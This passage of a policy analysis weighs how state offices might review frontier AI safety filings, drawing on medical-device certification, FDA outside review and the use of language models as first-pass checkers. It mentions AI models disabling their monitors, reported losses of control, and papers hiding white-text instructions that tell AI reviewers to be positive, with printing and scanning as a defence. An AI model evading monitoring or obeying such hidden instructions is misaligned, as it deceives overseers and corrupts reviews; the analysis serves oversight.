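Illinois's AI law avoids one of the loopholes in Facebook's first order, because the state will receive a redacted copy of every audit report without having to ask.

### What California's privacy agency will receive

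The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 with a budget of $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, will soon get filings from a great many companies. Its rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment from businesses that sell or share personal information, handle sensitive information, or use software to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Businesses also need one if they train certain kinds of AI, including facial recognition, on personal information.

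A business must now write the assessment before it starts one of these activities. A business that was already doing one before 2026 has until the end of 2027 to write it. The first submissions, covering 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028, and later ones are due every April.

Businesses won't send the assessments themselves. An earlier draft of the rules would have required a shortened version of each one, but the agency dropped that. A submission will contain:

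- the business's name, a contact person and the period covered
- the number of assessments it carried out or updated, in total and for each type of activity
- the categories of personal information involved
- an executive's declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments and that the submission is true.

An official can learn from a summary filing that a lender did four assessments, but not whether any of them found a problem. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to hand them over. The agency can also audit businesses and subpoena records. A full report must cover the activity's purpose and benefits, its possible harms to people's privacy, and the safeguards. If software makes a significant decision, the report must also explain the software's logic and the limits of that logic.

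The agency will have to choose whom to ask. If 10,000 businesses file and it reads 100 sets of reports a year, each has a 1% chance of being read. Comparing the filings with the state's register of data brokers would be a better way to begin than drawing names at random. The agency already runs that register, which lists companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Selling personal information triggers the duty to write an assessment, so a registered broker that reports none in April 2028 would need to explain why. A clerk could find every such broker in a day.

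A business could also use the thirty days to write an assessment that it should have written two years earlier. Snap took a week to answer the ICO's notice, and the first version it sent was dated that same day. The ICO learned much of what it knew by insisting on the three earlier versions, and California's agency could also ask for earlier drafts and their dates. An executive who had already sworn that the assessment was finished would then have to explain why it was written only after the agency asked for it.

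## What medical device regulators have learned from delegating reviews

A privacy lawyer with enough patience can find most of the faults in a data protection impact assessment, but few health ministries could judge the whole technical file for an artificial hip alone, because it contains metallurgy, wear tests and clinical data. The European Union gives this work to notified bodies, private organizations that a national government authorizes to certify products. A manufacturer picks and pays its notified body, much as Halden would its auditor. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and don't normally read each file. The United States leaves the decision to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gets part of its funding from company fees, but the FDA lets accredited outside firms do the first review of some simpler devices.

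Opinions of the European system have long varied. Cohen reported in *Notified bodies* (2012) that speakers in a US congressional debate had described it both as slick and efficient and as opaque and patchy.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified them. PIP was supposed to use an approved medical gel but filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

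TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance, but never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often.

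European law at the time allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products, but did not require them to. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that unannounced visits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's records could have exposed the fraud.

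An accountant could have checked the records without a chemist's help. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, it must be filling the other implants with something else. The check could still have failed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence from TÜV's inspectors. But inventing a supplier's invoices is harder than hiding drums of gel for a day.

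A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and hundreds of women had to return their damages. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV argued that it was required to inspect the manufacturing process but never the implants themselves.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed with that reading of the law in February 2017. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect device users, but left it to national courts to decide whether those users could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products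 GmbH*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) noted that those courts apply different rules. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The duty to act on evidence does little if a certifier gives ten days' notice of inspections and doesn't check the invoices, because it won't find much evidence that way. Illinois's AI law gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, but TÜV Rheinland had similar permission and didn't use it. It would be safer to list the records an auditor must examine, starting with the complete log of a developer's safety trials.

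### Sending reviewers a bad file

The PIP case can't show whether notified bodies notice a bad file, because PIP lied to its certifier. In 2012, the British Medical Journal and the Daily Telegraph tested this by inventing a hip implant based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for price quotes.

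Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says that notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip. According to Medindia, it passed even though its file stated that it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. One representative said that they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients, and the notified body's fee depended on whether the product passed. California and Illinois ban auditors from charging this way.

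A certificate from any notified body was valid across the EU, so a manufacturer needed to find only one that was lenient. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in a Seoul office block where reporters posing as representatives of a Chinese company discussed a license to sell in Europe. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports an allegation that an executive at another certifier, in Budapest, advised them on how to make their hip implant look European to patients.

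In 2014, the Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten presented the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges as a mesh implant for women with pelvic organ prolapse, and found three notified bodies willing to consider it for approval. The story became famous in 2018, when an international group of journalists published an investigation of medical implants.

The two stings tested different skills. The fake hip's worst fault was written in its file, so a careful reader should have caught it. The mesh came from a fruit bag, which a reviewer could have discovered only by requesting a sample and examining it. For AI, the corresponding skills are reading in a filing that a model disabled its monitor and testing the model to see whether it would.

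Both stings are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The reporters asked most of the notified bodies for a price, and quoting a price involves no review. Final approval would also have required inspecting a factory that did not exist. Because the reporters went looking for failures, the stings don't show how often a typical reviewer would miss a dangerous product.

A check of real files suggests that the problem went beyond a few bad salespeople. The Dutch health inspectorate asked the national public health institute, RIVM, to examine the files of two vaginal mesh implants that notified bodies had certified and that were still on sale in November 2019. RIVM's *Beoordeling van technische dossiers van twee transvaginale bekkenbodemmatjes* (2020) found major shortcomings in both files. In each, the manufacturer had used clinical data from other products without adequately showing that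 those products were equivalent to its own. RIVM cautioned that a poor file doesn't prove a product is unsafe.

The notified body for one of the two, the BSC Mesh made by A.M.I., suspended the mesh's certificate that same month. After RIVM's wider review of mesh files, manufacturers told RIVM that they were improving their documents, and some said that their notified bodies had audited them again and found the new files compliant. DQS Medizinprodukte's *EU Technical Documentation Assessment Certificate* shows that A.M.I.'s range of vaginal meshes, including the BSC Mesh PP 0, is now certified under the newer, stricter EU rules. It is harder to say whether patients are safer, because a company can correct a file without changing the product.

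The Dutch inspectorate learned this by sending two finished files to people who understood them, without taking over certification. GovOps, which will supervise California's independent verification organizations, could likewise send out a couple of completed assessments a year for expert review, if it had the right to see them. It could also copy the journalists by having an expert write a fake risk assessment with five errors, from an obvious contradiction to a subtle statistical mistake, and giving it to auditors to review. An auditor that missed the obvious errors should have to justify its designation.

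### Stricter rules and too few notified bodies

In May 2021, a new EU regulation replaced the old device rules and closed the gaps that the PIP case exposed. At least once every five years, a notified body must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer whose devices it certifies and test samples of the manufacturer's products. Manufacturers need better clinical evidence. Notified bodies had to reapply for authorization, and teams that included experts from other countries and the European Commission assessed them.

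Fierce Biotech counted 70 notified bodies in 2012, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. They had to review new devices and reassess thousands of existing ones whose certificates were due to expire. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates would expire between January 2023 and May 2024, and notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then, a third of what was needed.

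In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for devices approved under the old rules, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. It did this to stop hospitals from running out of products, but the extension also let those devices stay on sale for years longer. There were about 50 notified bodies by 2025, and in December of that year the Commission proposed loosening the system again, for instance by ending the five-year limit on certificates. Certification can still take 6 to 18 months, according to SGS, one of the notified bodies.

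The EU had good reason to raise its standard, since the old one let through the hip and the fruit netting. The trouble came because it set a deadline for manufacturers before enough reviewers had qualified. American states could repeat this. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 1 January 2028, and California has until that same day to publish its criteria for recognizing auditors. Illinois will therefore start requiring audits before anyone has used California's process to assess auditors.

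There are far fewer frontier AI companies to audit than device makers in Europe, so a queue of thousands won't form. But with only three or four auditors in the market, a regulator would be tempted to overlook poor work by one of them, as the EU did when it accepted old certificates it no longer trusted.

### The FDA's outside reviewers

Most devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In 1997, Congress allowed outside firms to review these applications. A company can hire an accredited firm, which questions it about the device until the firm is satisfied. The firm then sends the FDA the file, a memo explaining its reasoning, and a recommendation, and the FDA has 30 days to decide. An FDA supervisor generally needs to read only the memo if it is good; otherwise, the agency's staff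 review the whole file again.

Few companies use this route. Its share of 510(k) files peaked at 9.3% in 2008. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency accepted 67 such files, while it received 4,151 510(k) files in all, according to the FDA, so the share was about 1.6%. FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* gives the results since October 2022:

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
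|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Files closed so far | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| Outside firm recommended clearance | 77 | 67 | 61 | 28 |
| FDA cleared the device | 64 | 60 | 51 | 28 |
| FDA refused | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or otherwise closed | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The outside firms recommended clearance for all 233 closed files. Lenient review may not fully explain this, because a firm can keep asking for better evidence until the device deserves to pass, and a company with a hopeless device may give up before the firm sends anything to the FDA. But the FDA refused nine of the devices, and some of the 21 files that closed without a decision may also have been heading for refusal. If the FDA had accepted every recommendation, it would have cleared devices that its own review would have refused in at least 4% of the files, and perhaps as many as 13%.

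The FDA has tried to stop repeating the firms' work. In 2018 it set a goal of re-reviewing no more than 15% of their files by the end of the 2021 fiscal year. An assessment for the FDA by the consultancy Booz Allen used the share of files that the agency put on hold to request more information as a proxy for how often it repeated reviews. That share fell from 57% in 2018 to 35% in 2020. In 2025 the agency made 19 such requests on 61 closed files, so it put at most 31% of them on hold, and the hold times suggest that the share was at least about a quarter.

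Booz Allen found that many of the problems were minor enough for the outside firm to resolve with a clarification or justification, without new data. The most common problems concerned labeling, performance testing and the firm's own memo. Labeling and performance testing problems were also common in files that companies sent straight to the FDA, which don't include a memo because only outside firms write one. So the outside firms may be about as good as the companies' own staff at spotting what the FDA will ask, which is not a very high standard for a reviewer.

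The best available comparison of quality is old. *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* (Maisel, 2011) found that outside firms had reviewed 9.9% of the files for devices that companies later recalled, against 7.3% of the files for other devices. At those shares, if companies had recalled 5% of the devices that the FDA reviewed itself, they would have recalled about 7% of those that outside firms reviewed.

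The firms didn't necessarily cause this noticeable gap, because they reviewed a different mix of devices and Maisel's comparison did not adjust for that. Nearly 29% of recalls came from manufacturing errors, which a reviewer reading a design file can't foresee. Recall rates can also mislead badly when devices differ in risk. In another study, devices that went through the FDA's strictest process, which normally requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, presumably because they were riskier to begin with.

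The program has had one outright fraud. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew recognition of a reviewing firm that had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. A regulator can catch this kind of fraud without technical knowledge by calling the person who supposedly signed.

The FDA closely supervises the firms that review devices for it. It trains them, grades individual reviews, publishes statistics on the busier firms, and makes every firm reapply for recognition after three years. It can also choose which devices they may review. Its criteria favor devices that are low in risk, well understood, and possible to judge without combining several kinds of expertise, and a frontier model would meet none of these criteria.

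The FDA's staff reviewed about 4,000 files themselves in 2025, besides those that private firms reviewed. This daily practice teaches them what a good review looks like, so they can refuse the occasional device that a firm has recommended. A state office that delegates all of its technical work has nobody with that experience. The American program is therefore good evidence that private firms can do some of an expert agency's work, but weak evidence that they can replace the agency.

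### AI-enabled devices

The FDA also reviews many products that use AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports 1,614 on the agency's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most are in radiology, where software might flag a possible stroke on a brain scan. About 96% of those on the list in July 2025 had come through the 510(k) process, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

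Since a 510(k) file mainly compares a device with an older one, it may contain little evidence from patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that clinical performance studies were reported for about half of the devices when they were authorized, and that a quarter were reported to have had no such study. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomized trials. Fewer than a third reported results separately for men and women. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, also searched for later trials and could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time.

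Many of these products don't need a trial to test whether patients live longer. Software that measures the width of an artery, for example, can be useful if it measures accurately. But a device should at least work on people like those it will be used on, and an official can't tell whether it does from a file that gives no breakdown by age or sex.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. Some devices were recalled more than once, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual rate for 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with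 reported validation.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but the gap shrinks after adjusting for other device features. For a typical device with no other warning signs, Ren and colleagues estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are so uncertain that there may be no real difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%), and a missing clinical study is partly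 a marker for other features like this.

Still, anyone can see whether a file reports a clinical study. If a small regulator could examine only 100 of these devices closely, it would find about eight that were heading for a recall by choosing devices with no reported study, compared with about five by choosing at random. The gain is modest, but this kind of completeness check helps a regulator decide where to use its few experts. The same approach should work on AI filings, where an office could start with the developers whose summaries don't say how many trials they ran.

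Some faults would escape any reviewer. The most common problem users reported, for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people had not used the device as its maker expected. Many problems still emerge after even the FDA's strictest review. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports a study in which companies had recalled 35.2% of a group of high-risk devices by July 2025.

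The FDA has lost some of the staff who understand AI devices. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of the agency's employees, including reviewers of AI devices, and within days asked some of them to come back. A year later, Reuters reported that about 15 of the roughly 40 scientists in the agency's main AI research group had been laid off or left, and that its digital health center had lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

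It is hard to tell how this affected the quality of reviews. The FDA kept adding AI devices to its list. MedTech Dive reported that 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of device and could have several causes. An agency with fewer experts can also keep up its pace by asking fewer questions, and the effect would appear only in later recalls. Ren and colleagues found that recalled AI-enabled devices had been on the market for a median of 458 days before the recall.

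### Test standards and injury reports

Device regulators have help that reviewers of frontier AI mostly lack, including agreed tests. For example, a laboratory can run an artificial hip through five million simulated steps and weigh how much metal has worn off, and a second laboratory should get a similar result. An official who knows nothing about metal can then compare that result with a limit. The FDA recognizes nearly 1,500 standards, many of them for tests like this one. There is no such limit on how often an AI model may try to switch off its monitor, and no agreed way to measure it.

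The other is a steady supply of reports about problems. Maisel counted 182,394 reports of device problems between 1996 and 2009. The reports were incomplete, and many problems went unreported. Still, surgeons' complaints about ruptures exposed PIP after its certifier's eight visits had failed to. Nearly two-thirds of the reports Maisel counted concerned malfunctions, and most did not involve an injury. American manufacturers have to report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury.

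Legislators could add this malfunction rule to the frontier AI laws more easily than they could add notified bodies. California generally requires a report only after someone has been hurt, and its lawyers had to investigate OpenAI to learn of more than 80 losses of control. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report those likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. A small office could then compare those reports with the company's reassuring summaries. Regulators would need expert advice to define a malfunction, and companies would argue about what was "likely", but device makers have argued about the same word for decades and still file the reports.

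Even a large number of reports is of limited use for frontier models, because a company may replace a model before the reports reveal a pattern, and the worst accidents may be of a kind that has never happened before. Medical regulators face the same difficulty with generative AI. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device that uses it. In August the FDA published a discussion paper, open for comment until 19 October, asking how to evaluate such devices. It suggested adapting the way medical schools assess doctors, by first testing the software on benchmarks and then confirming its performance in clinical use. Despite having its own scientists and decades of experience, the FDA is still working out which tests an outside reviewer of these systems should apply.

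## Whether a small office can hire, fund or automate the expertise it lacks

The FDA can at least assign its own scientists to such questions. DIGIT announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes, less than two months before its first filings are due. How many more people DIGIT needs depends on how much work the filings create and how thoroughly it wants to review them.

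### How much work the filings create

As an illustration, suppose eight large developers register in New York, the top of the range that Brookings gave for California. If each publishes one framework and five transparency reports a year and sends four quarterly summaries, DIGIT would have 80 documents a year to review.

The number of commitments in a safety framework is a better guide to the work of reviewing it than the number of pages, because one page can hold a dozen commitments and the next none. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studies how companies revise their frameworks by splitting them into separate commitments and comparing twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. The earlier version in each pair had between 17 and 73 commitments, with an average of about 45. If an official needs 20 minutes to compare one commitment with the company's other documents, an average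 framework takes about 15 hours. A transparency report takes about as long, because the official has to check whether the company kept each commitment for that model.

The other hours in the table are guesses, and a working year is 1,600 hours after holidays, training and meetings.

| Filing | Number a year | Completeness check, hours each | Consistency check, hours each | Substantive assessment, hours each |
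|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 8 | 2 | 15 | 80 |
| Transparency reports | 40 | 1 | 15 | 80 |
| Quarterly summaries | 32 | 0.5 | 6 | 80 |
| **Total hours a year** | | 72 | 912 | 6,400 |
| **Full-time staff** | | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4 |

One lawyer could do both kinds of check on every filing and still have more than a third of the year left for writing to companies. This estimate rests on guesses, but even if every check took twice as long and twelve companies registered, the number Zhu counts as having published a framework, the office would need only two people.

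Substantive assessment needs four people on these assumptions, and probably more in practice, because specialists in different subjects can't stand in for one another.

The table has no column for independent testing because nobody can do it by reading. An expert who studied Halden's summary for a month would not find the 200 trials that Halden left out. Testing also requires paying for computing. METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents used about $400,000 of model credits, so one inquiry of that size a year for each of eight developers would cost about $3.2 million, excluding staff pay.

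The estimate also leaves out what happens after the reading, which may be most of the work. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had California's Department of Justice review the incident reports. An analysis for the Legislature put the department's costs under that version at about $2 million a year, to pay for eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and outside consultants. Legislators later gave the incident reports to Cal OES, but the department still asked for eight posts. Reading the reports was therefore probably a small part of what the eight would do, although the request may have stayed the same because government departments seldom lower one.

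### Hiring specialists

A small office can staff the first two levels, so the hard part is getting the four or more specialists. State budgets give a rough idea of their cost. For another bill, on human oversight of AI systems, Cal OES told the California Legislature that six posts in its IT and homeland security divisions would cost about $2.6 million a year after the first year. That is about $430,000 a post, including salary, benefits and other costs.

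AI companies pay experts much more than government does. In 2025 the ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while Anthropic and OpenAI advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. An expert who moved to government would also lose the shares, which for some employees are worth far more than the salary.

The work itself probably matters to recruits as well as pay. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though its advertised salaries only went up to about £145,000. It could offer them early access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and colleagues doing the same work. An engineer at DIGIT would have 32 short summaries a year to review and no right to run experiments on the models they describe. Someone good enough to assess the summaries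 would probably soon get bored.

A legal duty to employ experts doesn't solve this either. Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of subjects including AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments had to name those authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline, so their experts had no designated authority to join. Three specialists for each of the 27 countries would come to 81 people, and the EU's own AI Office, which planned in 2024 to employ more than 140 people in all roles, has been recruiting from the same labor market. Britain instead gave its existing regulators £10 million in February 2024 to build up their knowledge of AI. Split among ten regulators, that would pay for a few specialists each for a couple of years.

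### Borrowing them

New York is trying to borrow experts through the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, which the state launched in November. The center will be a network of more than 80 scientists who keep their jobs at universities around the state, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). It plans to recruit nationally in subjects that include biosecurity, hardware security and the behavior of AI systems that act on their own. Its interim directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia University, and it will work with DIGIT at the state's request.

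If 80 scientists each gave DIGIT two weeks a year, they would supply 6,400 hours, enough to cover the whole estimate for substantive assessment. Their universities would keep paying them, and none would have to give up a career. Not all of them would be useful, since an expert in mathematical proofs about software may be unable to assess pathogen risks. The center also has other work. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the center's researchers will study whether AI systems can be manipulated or can compromise people's privacy, which has little to do with the catastrophic risks in the RAISE Act.

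Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. The New York State Senate's text requires DIGIT to limit access to reports about internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information", and allows it to share the quarterly summaries with "other governmental entities". A professor at Columbia, a private university, doesn't clearly fit either category. DIGIT could probably solve this by hiring the professor as a consultant for two weeks under a contract that requires secrecy. It should settle this before the first summaries arrive, because otherwise the center could review only what companies have already published.

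Many academics who study AI have grants, consulting work or free computing from the companies they would be reviewing. A large network makes these conflicts easier to manage because DIGIT can leave out anyone with a tie to the company under review. If half the scientists had disqualifying ties, the other 40 could still cover the work in four weeks each. If an office's only staff biologist had such a tie, it would have no other biologist on staff to do the review.

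Engineers seconded from the companies would be much harder to use. An engineer on loan from Halden couldn't review Halden's four summaries, and Halden's rivals would reasonably object to the engineer reading the other 28 and then going back to Halden. But the engineer could help write the list of what every summary must contain, preferably alongside engineers from two competitors.

Some of that list already exists. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort the information into four groups: what a model can do, how the company uses it, the safeguards, and who makes decisions about it. They weigh the risks of disclosing each kind, and they wrote partly with the periodic reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act in mind. Halden's summary would do well on usage because it reported its 1,200 users and 50,000 daily tasks,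 but worse on safeguards because it didn't say how often the monitoring software catches a misbehaving model. DIGIT can turn a list like this into a regulation without employing anyone with the expertise to write the list.

Experts who already work for the companies can also help the state. Spangler reports that in September the New York attorney general's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

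### Charging the companies

New York has solved much of the money problem, because it can charge large developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act. If DIGIT employed two generalists and four specialists at the $430,000 that Cal OES estimated for each of its technical posts, the office would cost about $2.6 million a year, or $325,000 for each of eight developers. That would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that only just qualified as large, at $500 million a year.

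Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts the annual budget of CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models, at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI Action Plan. Congress would have to provide the other $69 million, whereas DIGIT can raise money by charging fees.

The fee does not raise state salary scales, though, so DIGIT may have to spend it on contractors instead of employees. It covers the cost of administering "the obligations imposed by this article", and the article doesn't require anyone to let the state test a model, so a developer that refused to pay for independent testing might win the dispute. The act also requires companies to pay "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If DIGIT chose revenue, the largest one or two companies would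 pay for most of the office, while equal shares would burden the smallest companies most.

The FDA has the longest experience of charging the companies it reviews. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees when they apply for approval, and in return the FDA has promised to meet review deadlines. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the FDA had used the money to increase its drug review staff by about three-quarters. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

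The fees helped the FDA hire people and review drugs faster, but their effect on the quality of its decisions is less clear. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines caused the harm, and the FDA accepted them to get the fees. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its targets with the industry, so companies regularly get a chance to ask for something in return.

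New York's fee doesn't involve that bargain. The companies aren't waiting for an approval, so they have no reason to ask for a deadline, and the act sets no expiry date for the fee. But while the FDA collects from hundreds of companies, DIGIT will collect from perhaps five to eight. If one of them paid a fifth of the budget, the governor would take its complaints about the budget seriously. The companies under review would also pay for every extra reviewer, which gives them a shared interest in keeping DIGIT small.

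Fees don't guarantee that the experts stay, either, since the FDA lost device reviewers in the 2025 dismissals despite its fee income.

### Letting a model do the reading

An office that can't hire readers can use a language model, and consistency checks suit one well. The work could go like this:

1. The model splits Halden's framework into separate commitments and copies out the exact words of each.
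2. When Halden publishes a transparency report, the model looks for the passage that deals with each commitment, copies it out, and marks the commitment as kept, changed, contradicted or missing.
3. An ordinary program, with no AI in it, searches the original documents for every quotation and rejects any row whose quotation isn't there.
4. An official reads the rows that the model has marked as a problem.

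Zhu's study of framework revisions used a similar method to measure how many of the changes to a framework a reader could learn about from the company's own explanation. The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. For 118 of these (30%), the explanation gave no hint of the change. For another 134, it named the general area but left out what had changed or in which direction. A reader who relied on the company's account would therefore have missed the substance of 64% of the changes.

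Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, counting four revisions that companies published without explanation. When companies did explain a revision, they failed to properly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

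An official with a week to compare both versions of the framework could have found that. DIGIT could save that time by using its rulemaking power to require a list of every changed commitment, as Zhu proposes. The best such list is a marked-up copy. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions but didn't for the largest, which contained 86 material changes.

The study also indicates how far an office can trust the model. The model, one of Anthropic's Claude family, filled in 710 rows, and the quotations matched the originals. Zhu then reread 244 of them. The model had misjudged how the commitment changed in only 4, but Zhu overruled it in 56 on whether the company had announced the change. Later rounds of checking altered many more rows, mostly on that question. A language model is evidently good at finding two sentences that differ, but much less reliable at deciding whether a vague sentence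 in an announcement discloses a change, which is the kind of question a compliance lawyer can answer.

Models may also grade too generously. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared the grades of ten models with those of human experts on 120 excerpts of compliance documents about AI systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam proctoring. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. But some models tended to give higher grades than the experts, despite instructions written to discourage flattery. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better. But the excerpts were easier to grade than real filings in one respect, because they described fictional systems and no company was trying to hide anything.

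A lenient model does the most harm if the office uses its grades to choose which filings to read. Halden's weak summary would get a decent grade, and no official would open it. Asking the model to list differences and gaps, without grades, is safer.

### What automation would save

In the workload estimate, checking frameworks and transparency reports for consistency covered 48 documents with 45 commitments each, or 2,160 rows. At 20 minutes a row, that took 720 hours. Now suppose a model screens the rows first. If 2% of the rows contain a real problem, and the model catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest by mistake, it would flag about 145 rows, including 39 with real problems. An official could read the flagged rows in 48 hours, and the office would miss about four problems.

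That is worthwhile, but it saves less than half of one person's year. Automation helps most with work a small office could already staff and is least reliable for the work it can't. It would add more by covering material the office would otherwise never open. No official has time to check every job advertisement and blog post from eight companies against the companies' frameworks, but a model could do this overnight. Such a search would have found Halden's recruitment post about its coding agent's access to the training servers.

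Three-quarters of the marked rows in this example are false alarms, so someone has to check each one before the office writes to a company. The FDA's experience shows why that person needs to know the subject. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff an assistant called Elsa to summarize documents and help with reviews. CNN reported the next month that some employees had caught it inventing studies and misrepresenting real ones. The FDA's leaders replied that staff didn't have to use it. The employees caught the mistakes because they knew the research. A DIGIT lawyer could search Halden's report to confirm that it doesn't mention an evaluator, but couldn't tell whether the model was right that Halden's trials were badly designed.

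Companies will also learn to write for the model. If Halden knows or guesses which model DIGIT uses, it can run its own draft through the same one and revise it until the model flags nothing. This could improve the filing, for example if Halden fills in a missing evaluator, but Halden could also learn which vague phrases get past. More crudely, a company could hide instructions in the document. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text on a white page. An office can remove hidden text by printing and scanning the document, so that the model gets only what a human could see.

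Companies will surely use AI to draft their filings, which creates a subtler problem. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tend to score their own writing above text by people, even when human readers rate the two as equally good. If the same model wrote Halden's summary and did DIGIT's first reading of it, it might well rate the summary too highly. It would also tend to miss whatever it had missed while writing.

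It is hard to avoid reviewing the largest developers' filings with their own models, because they make the best ones. The FDA's Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude at launch. That was harmless for drug applications, but DIGIT will be reading filings from Anthropic. Zhu had the same problem, since Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the documents. By Zhu's figures, 62% of the changes in Anthropic's two revisions were not properly identified, against 66% for the other companies. This small gap gives no sign of favoritism but doesn't rule out a modest amount.

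Using a competitor's model would solve that problem, but DIGIT can't send Halden's confidential summary to a rival's servers. DIGIT's most practical option is probably to run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Such models are some months behind the best ones, but that matters little for comparing two documents. The office could run two from different makers and have the lawyer read any row where their results differ.

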